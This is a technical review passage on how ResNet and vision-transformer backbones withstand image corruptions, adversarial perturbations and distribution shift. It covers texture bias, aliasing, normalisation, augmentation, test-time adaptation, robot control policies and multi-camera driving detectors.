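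One explanation for these losses is that ImageNet networks recognise objects by surface patterns, which noise and blur destroy, and make little use of outlines, which mostly survive. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made 1,280 of these from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, across 16 categories, using style transfer, which repaints one image with the patterns of another. ResNet-50's top prediction for an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant was Indian elephant.

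Ten people and four networks classified the texture-swapped images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. The other networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet.

The team then built Stylized ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape in 81% of cases, so the preference for texture comes from the training data and not from convolution itself. Training on stylized and ordinary images together lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 but reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. By the same multiplication as before, accuracy on corrupted images rose from about 39% to 45%. A final round of training on ordinary photographs restored the clean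 accuracy but raised the mCE to 73.8, reversing more than half of the improvement.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network's preference for shape, but one of their results fits that explanation poorly. The network trained only on stylized images had the strong shape preference, yet its mCE was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's. It did better on noise and worse on most kinds of blur. Its accuracy on corrupted images was again about 39%, but its clean accuracy was only 60.2%. The lower clean accuracy raised its relative robustness to 0.65, which wouldn't help a robot because the network was no more accurate on corrupted images.

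Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effects of shape and style. They trained ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, using edge maps (line drawings computed from the photographs), stylized images or combinations of these. They then added ordinary photographs to the training data and fine-tuned each network. All the networks were about 87% accurate on clean images.

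| Training images | Shape answers on 100 mixtures | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

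Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Only the network trained on ordinary photographs gave fewer shape answers than the most robust network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylizing works as strong augmentation because it varies the look of the images while keeping them close to real photographs, and that the shape preference is a by-product. Their experiments with 200 classes and with ResNet-50 support this. The result also matters for robot arms, where researchers have tried using shape bias to predict how well a policy copes with changed scenes.

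### Are ImageNet networks biased towards texture at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They object that the texture pictures also carry colour and pieces of outline, and that in the mixtures the texture covers more area than the shape because it fills the background as well as the object. They also point out that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories' silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

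Instead of setting two cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, removed colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Nine large pieces disrupt the overall shape, and 36 small ones also break up local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear. The figures are fractions of the accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

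| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shape was removed. Wightman and colleagues' modern training recipe more than doubled the 28% figure without changing the architecture.

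These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that ResNet-50 recognises objects mainly by texture, but a weaker version of that claim could still be true. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the filter removed only about half of the fine detail, yet the network lost 20% of its accuracy while people lost 2%. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture crowded with bottles as a bottle texture, although every bottle in it has an outline.

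Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both methods. When convolutional networks could choose among all the ImageNet classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the original mixtures and the texture in 21%, so the well-known percentages describe a minority of answers. Shape bias is also a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues made separate shape and texture pictures and scored how highly a network ranks the correct class for each. The standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, which is practically balanced, compared with 0.77 on the old one. However, they chose ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, which may itself pull the score towards balance.

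The two tests also give different results for adversarial training, which is training on images altered to cause errors. It appears to increase shape preference strongly on the old mixtures but has no significant effect on the new pictures. For someone choosing a backbone, the size of the cue matters more than whether it is called shape or texture. A standard ResNet-50 depends on fine local detail, which both blur and noise damage.

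### Why a shift of one pixel can change the answer

Another explanation concerns the stride of 2 with which ResNet-50 shrinks its feature maps five times. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the problem with one row of numbers:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max pooling over pairs turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one place to the left and wraps around, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern disappears although the content is the same. This effect, which also makes striped shirts shimmer on television, is called aliasing. A layer that keeps every second value can't represent a pattern that changes too quickly, and produces a false, coarser one instead.

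Zhang's remedy is to blur before discarding values. The pooling layer takes the maximum at every position, applies a small blur, and then keeps every second result. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75 throughout. The largest difference between the two outputs falls from 1 to 0.25.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's companion test, ImageNet-P, includes sequences in which a photograph shifts sideways one pixel per frame. Based on their figures, ResNet-50's top prediction changes in about 4.8% of these steps, or roughly three times in 60 frames.

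Blurring helps less in a full network than in the example. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the top prediction of a network with blurring when the pictures were unlike the training images. They suspect the cause is nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which can create new fine patterns after the blur. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) points out that training on shifted images doesn't remove the cause.

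*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a different method, adaptive polyphase sampling. The layer compares grids of values, such as the odd and even positions in a row, and keeps the one with the most energy. When the image moves by one pixel, the grid with the most energy moves with it. This gives perfect consistency for whole-pixel shifts, but a moving camera rarely shifts the picture by a whole number of pixels.

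Vision transformers also downsample, and *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured the effect of whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts on a small one, XCiT-Nano. The unmodified network's prediction stayed the same after 83.7% of whole-pixel shifts and 82.0% of half-pixel shifts. Adaptive sampling raised these figures to 100% and 87.5% but lowered accuracy by two points. A redesign that suppresses aliasing throughout the network reached 99.2% and 98.7% with no loss of accuracy. For ResNets, *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) finds that the blurred versions are more consistent and more accurate.

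Aliasing could also explain part of the damage from noise, because downsampling can turn fine grain into coarser patterns that later layers process as image content. The shift tests don't measure how large that part is.

### Batch normalisation with the wrong averages

With its stored averages, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, a batch normalisation layer computes

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

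where x is a feature value, μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation of that feature map, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 2, γ is 1 and β is 0. A strong response of 14 becomes 2. Now let fog halve the contrast, so that every value in the map is half as large. The same response is 7, which the layer turns into −1.5, and a ReLU then sets it to zero. The true mean and standard deviation in fog are 5 and 1, and with these the layer would again produce 2.

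Real corruptions are messier, since noise adds false responses as well as rescaling true ones, but an experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that much of the information survives inside the network. They fixed the convolutional weights of a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scales and shifts, γ and β, on corrupted images. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% under Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% under speckle noise. They trained on the same corruptions that they tested, so the result is useful for diagnosis but is not a fair benchmark. The experiment shows that rescaling can recover useful features. It does not measure how much harm stored averages do, because the network used group normalisation, which takes its averages from the current image.

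Some robot policies avoid stored averages for other reasons. Diffusion Policy, for example, replaces batch normalisation with group normalisation in its ResNet to make training more stable.

### What augmentation and more data achieve

Denoising images before classifying them can make ResNet-50 less robust. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard denoising filter first, the network's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter also removed detail from images that had no noise. Evening out local contrast instead, and training the network for a few more epochs on the adjusted images, lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 74.5.

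Training on altered images makes ResNet-50 more robust to corruption. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of a photograph. DeepAugment passes the photograph through an image-to-image network and disturbs that network's internal values, which creates distortions without anyone designing them by hand. According to *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), AugMix helps even against corruptions absent from training. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) for ResNet-50 of 65.3 with AugMix, 60.4 with DeepAugment and 53.6 with both. In all three cases, accuracy on clean images was within about two points of the standard network's.

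Recent gains on small networks are more modest. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) applied its training method to ResNet-18 with eight random seeds. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 32.9% to an average of 35.4%, with individual seeds ranging from 34.2% to 37.6%, while clean accuracy fell by up to one point. The best seed was almost two points ahead of the second best, so a single run could have overstated the typical gain.

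More training data also helps. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 models in *Beyond Accuracy* and found that both convolutional networks and transformers kept a greater share of their clean accuracy under corruption when trained on the larger ImageNet-21k rather than ordinary ImageNet. Mao and colleagues list a very large vision transformer with an mCE of 31.4, but such a model is too big for most robots.

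### Adapting while the robot works

Test-time adaptation changes a network during use, without labels. Its simplest form replaces the stored averages in batch normalisation with averages from the camera's current images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 this way, without changing any learned weight. This is a larger gain than AugMix gives, and the method also improves networks trained with augmentation.

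Other kinds of adaptation improve accuracy less. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adjusts the stored example of each class in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. This raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.7% to 26.3%. TDA, an older method in the same comparison, reached 25.8% but lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%.

Each batch in the benchmark mixes many kinds of object under one corruption, so its averages reflect the corruption. A robot's successive frames mostly show the same scene, so a batch of 64 frames, which covers about two seconds at 30 frames a second, may hold little more information than a single image. In the last group of ResNet-50's layers, one image supplies only 49 values for each feature map, too few for a reliable average.

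Adapting to the new averages can then cause errors even on good images, by removing the signal for something that appears in every frame. Suppose a feature responds to red surfaces and has a stored mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An arm works above a red tray, and the feature averages 4 in every frame. With the stored numbers, the layer outputs 3, signalling red. With a mean re-estimated from those frames, it outputs 0, as if the tray had an ordinary colour.

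A designer can limit the damage by mixing old and new averages:

μ = (1 − w)μ(stored) + wμ(new)

With w at 0.1, the mean in this example moves only from 1 to 1.3, and the output is still 2.7. A small w also limits the correction when the robot drives into real fog. Collecting the new averages over several minutes and places makes them more representative, but the network then reacts late to a sudden change, such as the entrance to a tunnel.

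Adaptation also complicates testing, because the same image can produce different actions depending on the frames before it. In a closed loop, the robot's own movements determine which frames come next. If bad averages cause the arm to hover over the red tray, the following frames show the tray again, and the averages stay bad.

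## Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared under matched training

ResNets lose much of their accuracy on blurred, noisy and unfamiliar images. If convolution itself causes this loss, a robot's designer should switch to a vision transformer. If the training recipe or some detail of the ResNet design causes it, a better convolutional network would do just as well.

A vision transformer cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. In an attention layer, every patch i then gathers information from all patches j:

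output(i) = Σ w(i, j) v(j)

Here v(j) is a vector computed from patch j. The weights w(i, j) add up to 1 over all j and depend on how well the contents of patches i and j match. Unlike a convolution, attention can link opposite corners of the image in the first layer, with weights that change from image to image.

### Why early comparisons misled

Early studies reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) objects that these studies did not match the models in size or training. They typically compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The training data, number of epochs and augmentation often differed too. ResNet-50 was usually trained with its old recipe, which used little augmentation, while some of the transformers were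 trained on far larger image collections. Any of these differences could have produced the gap in robustness.

For a fairer test, Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. Clean accuracy was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. The team started with each network's usual training recipe, then applied parts of the transformer's recipe to the ResNet to see which parts mattered.

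### Attacks on equally sized networks

Without special training, neither DeiT-S nor ResNet-50 withstood a standard attack. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, reduced both networks to 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, or four of the 255 steps in pixel brightness. At a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 17.8%.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on attacked images. At 4/255, DeiT-S reached 35.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 26.4%. Copying more of the transformer's recipe did not help ResNet-50, whose training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with strong augmentation. Changing its activation function from the ReLU to the GELU, which DeiT-S uses, closed the gap. The ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the standard normal cumulative distribution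 function, so its slope changes smoothly. Adversarial training relies on gradients, and a smooth slope makes them more useful. With the GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%, with a clean accuracy of 67.4% against 66.5% for DeiT-S.

Data augmentation explained the difference between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under a patch attack. The attacker placed four textured patches over at most 10% of the image, and neither network had adversarial training. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S's training had included CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another and so resembles the attack. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and also adding random colour and geometry changes raised it to 52.4%.

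These experiments hold size, data and clean accuracy nearly constant, and support the conclusion that convolution does not in itself make a network easier to attack. The two architectures may still fail in different ways. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes experiments in which transformers lost more accuracy than ResNets when an attacker changed the phase of an image's spatial frequencies, which encodes much of the image's global structure.

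### Natural shift and the details of the design

Changing the training recipe did not close the gap under natural shift. The next table gives the accuracies that Bai and colleagues measured after 100 epochs. They label their ImageNet-C results as mean corruption errors, which are usually divided by AlexNet's errors, but the values fit plain error rates. The table therefore shows them converted to accuracies.

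| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, customary recipe | 76.9% | 42.1% | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 44.4% | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 47.7% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, distilled from DeiT-S | 76.7% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 52.0% | 13.0% | 12.2% |

ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard to recognise, for example because of fog or a partly hidden object. It is a poor test for this comparison because its makers selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The other two shifted sets do not have this bias, and DeiT-S was ahead on both. DeiT-S also did better on corrupted images than ResNet-101, a network twice its size, when both trained for 300 epochs. It classified 57.2% of them correctly and ResNet-101 54.2%, although their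 clean accuracies were again nearly equal.

Bai and colleagues' comparison supports the claim that something in the design of DeiT-S helps, but not their stronger claim that the credit belongs to its "self-attention-like architectures", because the two networks differ in much more than attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested the other differences by building them into convolutional networks. They trained all the smaller networks with the 300-epoch recipe designed for DeiT and kept the computation per image close to that of DeiT-S.

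They started from ResNets with depthwise convolutions, in which each kernel processes a single feature map, and made three changes:

- **Patches.** One convolution with a 16 by 16 kernel and a stride of 16 replaces the ResNet's first convolution and pooling layer. Vision transformers cut their patches in the same way, so this part of a transformer is itself a convolution.
- **Larger kernels.** Most of the networks use 11 by 11 kernels instead of 3 by 3, so each position draws on a wider area. With depthwise convolutions this adds little computation.
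- **Fewer intermediate steps.** Each block has one normalisation layer and one activation function instead of three of each.

The table shows the results for the most robust of their four small designs, which arranges its layers like a ConvNeXt.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Stylized ImageNet | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 48.8% | 9.9% | 39.2% | 27.7% |
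| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 57.2% | 16.2% | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Depthwise ResNet | 79.7% | 52.1% | 12.9% | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| The same with all three changes | 79.2% | 59.1% | 20.2% | 48.7% | 35.2% |

On their own, the patches raised this network's accuracy on corrupted images by 4.0 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.8. Patches of 4 pixels instead lowered accuracy on corrupted images by a point. Removing the extra normalisation and activation layers raised accuracy by 2.9 points on corrupted images and 0.8 on clean ones. However, clean accuracy fell to 67.8% when the remaining activation was in one wrong position.

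All four designs beat DeiT-S on all four shifted test sets, though one led by only half a point on ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues chose kernel sizes and layer positions after seeing results on these same test sets, which favours their networks somewhat. DeiT-S also stayed ahead on ImageNet-A at the standard image size. Even so, the experiment shows that a network without attention can match this transformer's robustness to corruption and changes of style. The standard ResNet-50, however, was well behind in both studies.

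### Comparing the backbones that people can download

Most robotics laboratories download a pretrained backbone rather than train one from scratch on ImageNet, and the available weights differ in architecture, training data and training method at once. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared such weights in more than 1,500 training runs. The tasks included classifying ordinary, satellite and medical images, detecting and outlining objects, finding similar images, and handling test images that differ from the training data. The backbones included ResNets, ConvNeXts, plain vision transformers and SwinV2, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Some were trained on labelled images, some on captioned images, and some by self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels.

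To combine different kinds of scores, the team converted each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lay above or below the average of all backbones. ConvNeXt-Base, trained with labels on ImageNet-21k, came first overall. It also led in detection, segmentation, image retrieval and classification under distribution shift, while SwinV2-Base led in ordinary classification. In one test close to driving, the team trained detectors to find cars in about 10,000 street scenes from a video game, then tested them on real street photographs. ConvNeXts took the top three places. The ranking does not show how large the leads were.

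These results show that a convolutional network was an excellent choice among the weights available in 2023, but they do not show that convolution was the reason. ConvNeXt-Base had more labelled training data than many of its rivals. Goldblum and colleagues excluded almost every model larger than ConvNeXt-Base, and transformers gained more from scale. The rank correlation between the amount of pretraining data and overall performance was 0.72 for transformers and 0.33 for convolutional networks. Transformers also gained more from fine-tuning, so a comparison of frozen encoders may favour convolutional networks.

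Hesse and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences in their study of 326 models. They define three measures of robustness, each relative to clean accuracy:

adversarial robustness = √(accuracy under FGSM × accuracy under PGD) / clean accuracy

corruption robustness = average accuracy on ImageNet-C / clean accuracy

out-of-domain robustness = geometric mean of (accuracy on a shifted set / clean accuracy) over five sets

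FGSM attacks an image with one step along the gradient, and PGD uses several smaller steps. The five shifted sets contain artistic renditions, sketches, stylized photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes. For each comparison, Hesse and colleagues averaged over groups of models matched as closely as possible in other respects. Bold marks statistically significant differences (p < 0.05).

| Change | Clean accuracy | Adversarial | Corruption | Out-of-domain |
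|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-21k, convolutional | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-21k, transformers | **0.81 → 0.84** | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Supervised to self-supervised, frozen | 0.81 → 0.75 | **0.20 → 0.10** | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Supervised to self-supervised, fine-tuned | **0.81 → 0.84** | **0.16 → 0.24** | 0.67 → 0.73 | **0.58 → 0.73** |
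| Convolutional to transformer | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.11 → 0.20 | **0.62 → 0.69** | **0.54 → 0.62** |

More data helped transformers under natural shift but lowered their adversarial robustness from 0.21 to 0.17. That drop is significant only at p < 0.2, a loose threshold that about one comparison in five would meet by chance alone. Self-supervised pretraining helped when the whole network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, but adversarial robustness halved when the features were frozen and only a new final layer was trained. The self-supervised models were often trained on more images, so their advantage after fine-tuning may come from the extra data as much as from the training method.

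Hesse and colleagues used only convolutional networks from 2020 or later and paired them with transformers of nearly the same size. Both groups had an average clean accuracy of 0.81, but average corruption robustness was 0.62 for the convolutional networks and 0.69 for the transformers, which means they classified about 50% and 56% of corrupted images correctly. These results support an average advantage for existing transformers under natural shift. They are compatible with the work of Wang and colleagues, who showed what a convolutional network can achieve rather than how the average one performs. Individual networks differ far more than the two averages. ConvNeXtV2-Base, a convolutional network with self-supervised pretraining, scored 0.79 for corruption robustness, compared with 0.66 for the plain transformer ViT-B/16 and 0.51 for ResNet-50.

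One result from the same study needs checking before it is relied on. Networks trained for 600 epochs with the recipe of Wightman and colleagues had an average corruption robustness of 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the usual recipes. Hesse and colleagues suspect overfitting. But a score of 0.06 means that the networks classified about 5% of corrupted images correctly, while the ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation classified 49% correctly. A mismatch between these weights and the test's image preprocessing might also explain the low score.

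Large comparisons of adversarial robustness have produced different results. Transformers had higher average adversarial robustness in Hesse and colleagues' study, but the difference was not statistically significant. Goldblum and colleagues found transformers more vulnerable to PGD than convolutional networks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy compared architectures trained with the same self-supervised methods. The transformer was less robust than ResNet-50 when both were trained with MoCoV3, but more robust when both were trained with DINO. The effect of architecture evidently depends on how the network was trained, and perhaps on the attack.

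Çağatan and colleagues also tested frozen ResNet-50 backbones inside larger systems. On ImageNet, the MoCoV3 backbone lost 46% of its accuracy under attack, and the supervised backbone lost 55%. When the backbones were used in a person detector, the loss was 79% for both. A robustness advantage measured in classification can therefore disappear when the features are passed to a different head.

### Robot control without a deliberate shift

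Two studies compare ResNet and transformer encoders on control tasks, but only in scenes like those in the demonstrations. They do not show how the encoders compare when the table top or camera position changes.

*DynaFLIP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained image encoders on 260,000 clips of people and robots handling objects. Each clip provides three vectors, which represent the visual change between two frames, a description of the task in words, and the movement of points in 3D. Training shrinks the triangle between the vectors for matching data and keeps it larger for mismatched data. This should lead the encoder to represent the things that move when a robot acts.

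The team froze the encoder and trained a small policy on 15 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 25 demonstrations for each. The average success rate was 78.9% with the transformer DINOv2-B/14 as the encoder and 78.5% with a ResNet-50. Each task had 25 trials, so the difference is one or two trials out of 375. The team reports the best checkpoint from each training run, which probably inflates both figures slightly.

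With the training objective held fixed, architecture hardly mattered, and pretraining mattered more. DINOv2 without the new objective scored 74.9%, and VC-1, a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images, scored 60.8%. LIV, a ResNet trained on videos of people, scored 76.0%.

ResNets did less well on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with language instructions. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned small adapters inside each encoder together with a diffusion policy. Two ResNets trained on videos, LIV and R3M, succeeded in 67.5% and 40.4% of trials, while four existing transformers scored between 74.4% and 79.1%. The encoders differed in pretraining data and objectives as well as architecture, so the results don't show which of these caused the gap.

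*DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (Egbe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two small encoders in the same diffusion policy. The first was a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. The second was a vision transformer with 21 million parameters, distilled from DINOv3's large teacher, which had been trained on far more images. The robot had to push a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), lift a cube (Lift), move a can (Can) and put a square nut on a peg (Square).

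| Task | ResNet-18: scratch / frozen / fine-tuned | Transformer: scratch / frozen / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.78 / 0.53 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.39 / 0.84 |
| Lift | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Can | 0.90 / 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.90 |
| Square | 1.00 / 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.60 / 0.90 |

After fine-tuning, the transformer leads by ten points on Can, a result Egbe and colleagues emphasise, but ResNet-18 leads by the same margin on Square. Their published configuration sets ten test trials, so a ten-point lead is probably a difference of one trial. On Push-T, ResNet-18 scores 0.89 and the fine-tuned transformer 0.84, although Egbe and colleagues name the transformer as the best. The study therefore gives no good reason to prefer either encoder with fine-tuning.

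The differences are larger without pretraining. On Can and Square together, ResNet-18 trained from scratch succeeded in about 19 of 20 trials and the transformer in about 10. Chi and colleagues saw the same weakness in a transformer trained from scratch on few demonstrations. With frozen encoders, neither architecture was consistently better. The transformer did much better on Square and somewhat worse on Can and Push-T. Small images may have limited the transformer's performance, since the published configuration crops them to 76 by 76 pixels, which fits only 16 whole patches, compared with 196 in a standard 224-pixel image.

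## Driving cameras in fog, darkness and partial failure

A self-driving car usually has several cameras pointing in different directions. A 3D object detector combines their images to estimate each vehicle's or pedestrian's position in metres, size, orientation and speed. Many detectors run every image through the same backbone, often a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, and then project the features into a bird's-eye view, a single map of the surroundings seen from above. Later layers find the objects in this map.

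Planning software can use the same map. Barın, Aydemir and Güney (2024) note in *Robust Bird's Eye View Segmentation by Adapting DINOv2* that driving programs perform very well with a true map but worse with a predicted one.

### From several images to one map

The projection relies on the known position, direction and lens of each camera. For a point p in the scene, the pixel q at which camera i sees it is

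q = K(i) E(i) p

where E(i) converts the point to the camera's own coordinates and K(i) applies the focal length and the image centre. Dividing by the point's distance ahead of the camera then gives a pixel position. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image centre at column 800. A car 10 m ahead and 2 m to the right appears at column 800 + 1,000 × 2/10 = 1,000, and so does a car 20 m ahead and 4 m to the right. The pixel gives a direction but no distance, so the network has to infer the distance from what the image shows.

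Depth-based methods such as BEVDet predict a probability for each of many possible depths and spread each image feature along its line of sight in those proportions. Depth-free methods start from a point in the scene and look up the image features at the pixel where it would appear. SimpleBEV does this for every cell of a 3D grid and averages over the cameras, while DETR3D does it for a few hundred candidate objects. With depth-free methods, every point along a line of sight receives the same image feature, so later layers must determine which point holds the object.

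If snow weakens the backbone's response to a car, both kinds of method have weaker evidence to work with. A depth-based method also uses the damaged features to determine where to place that evidence. If it places the car from the example at a depth of 15 m instead of 10, the features land 15 m ahead and 3 m to the right, about 5 m from the true position. On nuScenes, the dataset most of these detectors train on, a detection counts as correct only if its centre is within 4 m of the true one, and the strictest threshold is half a metre. The misplaced car would therefore count as both a missed object and a false detection.

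### The RoboBEV benchmark

nuScenes contains 1,000 drives of 20 seconds in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *RoboBEV*, altered its validation images in eight ways, at three severities each, and tested 26 camera-based detectors. The journal version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), covers 33 models, three of which combine cameras with lidar.

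The main measure is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1:

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ max(0, 1 − error)] / 10

The mean average precision (mAP) falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The sum covers five kinds of error in the boxes that match a real object: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked. DETR3D has an mAP of 0.347 and its five terms add up to 2.49, which gives an NDS of 0.422. Xie and colleagues use the term "resilience rate" for relative robustness, which here is a ratio of two NDS values.

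The next table gives scores averaged over the three severities. The last column averages the relative robustness of the 22 detector versions for which the benchmark lists every corruption.

| Corruption | DETR3D (clean 0.422) | BEVDet, ResNet-50 (clean 0.377) | Average share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.191 | 0.063 | 35% |
| Darkness | 0.279 | 0.110 | 45% |
| Lost frames | 0.260 | 0.192 | 57% |
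| Motion blur | 0.266 | 0.206 | 59% |
| Dead cameras | 0.286 | 0.249 | 66% |
| Fewer colours | 0.318 | 0.241 | 69% |
| Fog | 0.391 | 0.246 | 77% |
| Excess brightness | 0.400 | 0.257 | 79% |

Snow and darkness reduce performance the most. The dead-camera test permanently switches off two, four or five of the six cameras, whereas the lost-frame test drops each camera at random from moment to moment, with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6.

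These shares overstate the detectors' robustness. Averaged over the severities, only 39% of the cameras still work in the dead-camera test, yet the detectors keep 66% of their score. Half of the NDS measures the accuracy of the boxes that a detector finds, and those boxes can stay accurate even when whole sides of the car have no working camera.

### Why a better detector can lose a larger share

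| Detector | Explicit depth | Frames | Clean NDS | Average corrupted NDS | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | No | One | 0.422 | 0.299 | 71% |
| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 | No | One | 0.460 | 0.326 | 71% |
| BEVFormer, base | No | Several | 0.517 | 0.313 | 60% |
| Sparse4D | No | Several | 0.544 | 0.299 | 55% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | Yes | One | 0.377 | 0.195 | 52% |
| BEVDepth | Yes | One | 0.406 | 0.231 | 57% |
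| BEVerse, smallest version | Yes | Several | 0.467 | 0.227 | 49% |
| SOLOFusion, full version | Yes | Several | 0.538 | 0.347 | 65% |

Sparse4D scores 0.12 higher than DETR3D on clean images, but the two score the same on corrupted images. Across all the detectors, those that score higher on clean images usually score higher on corrupted ones too, but they do not tend to keep a larger share of their clean score.

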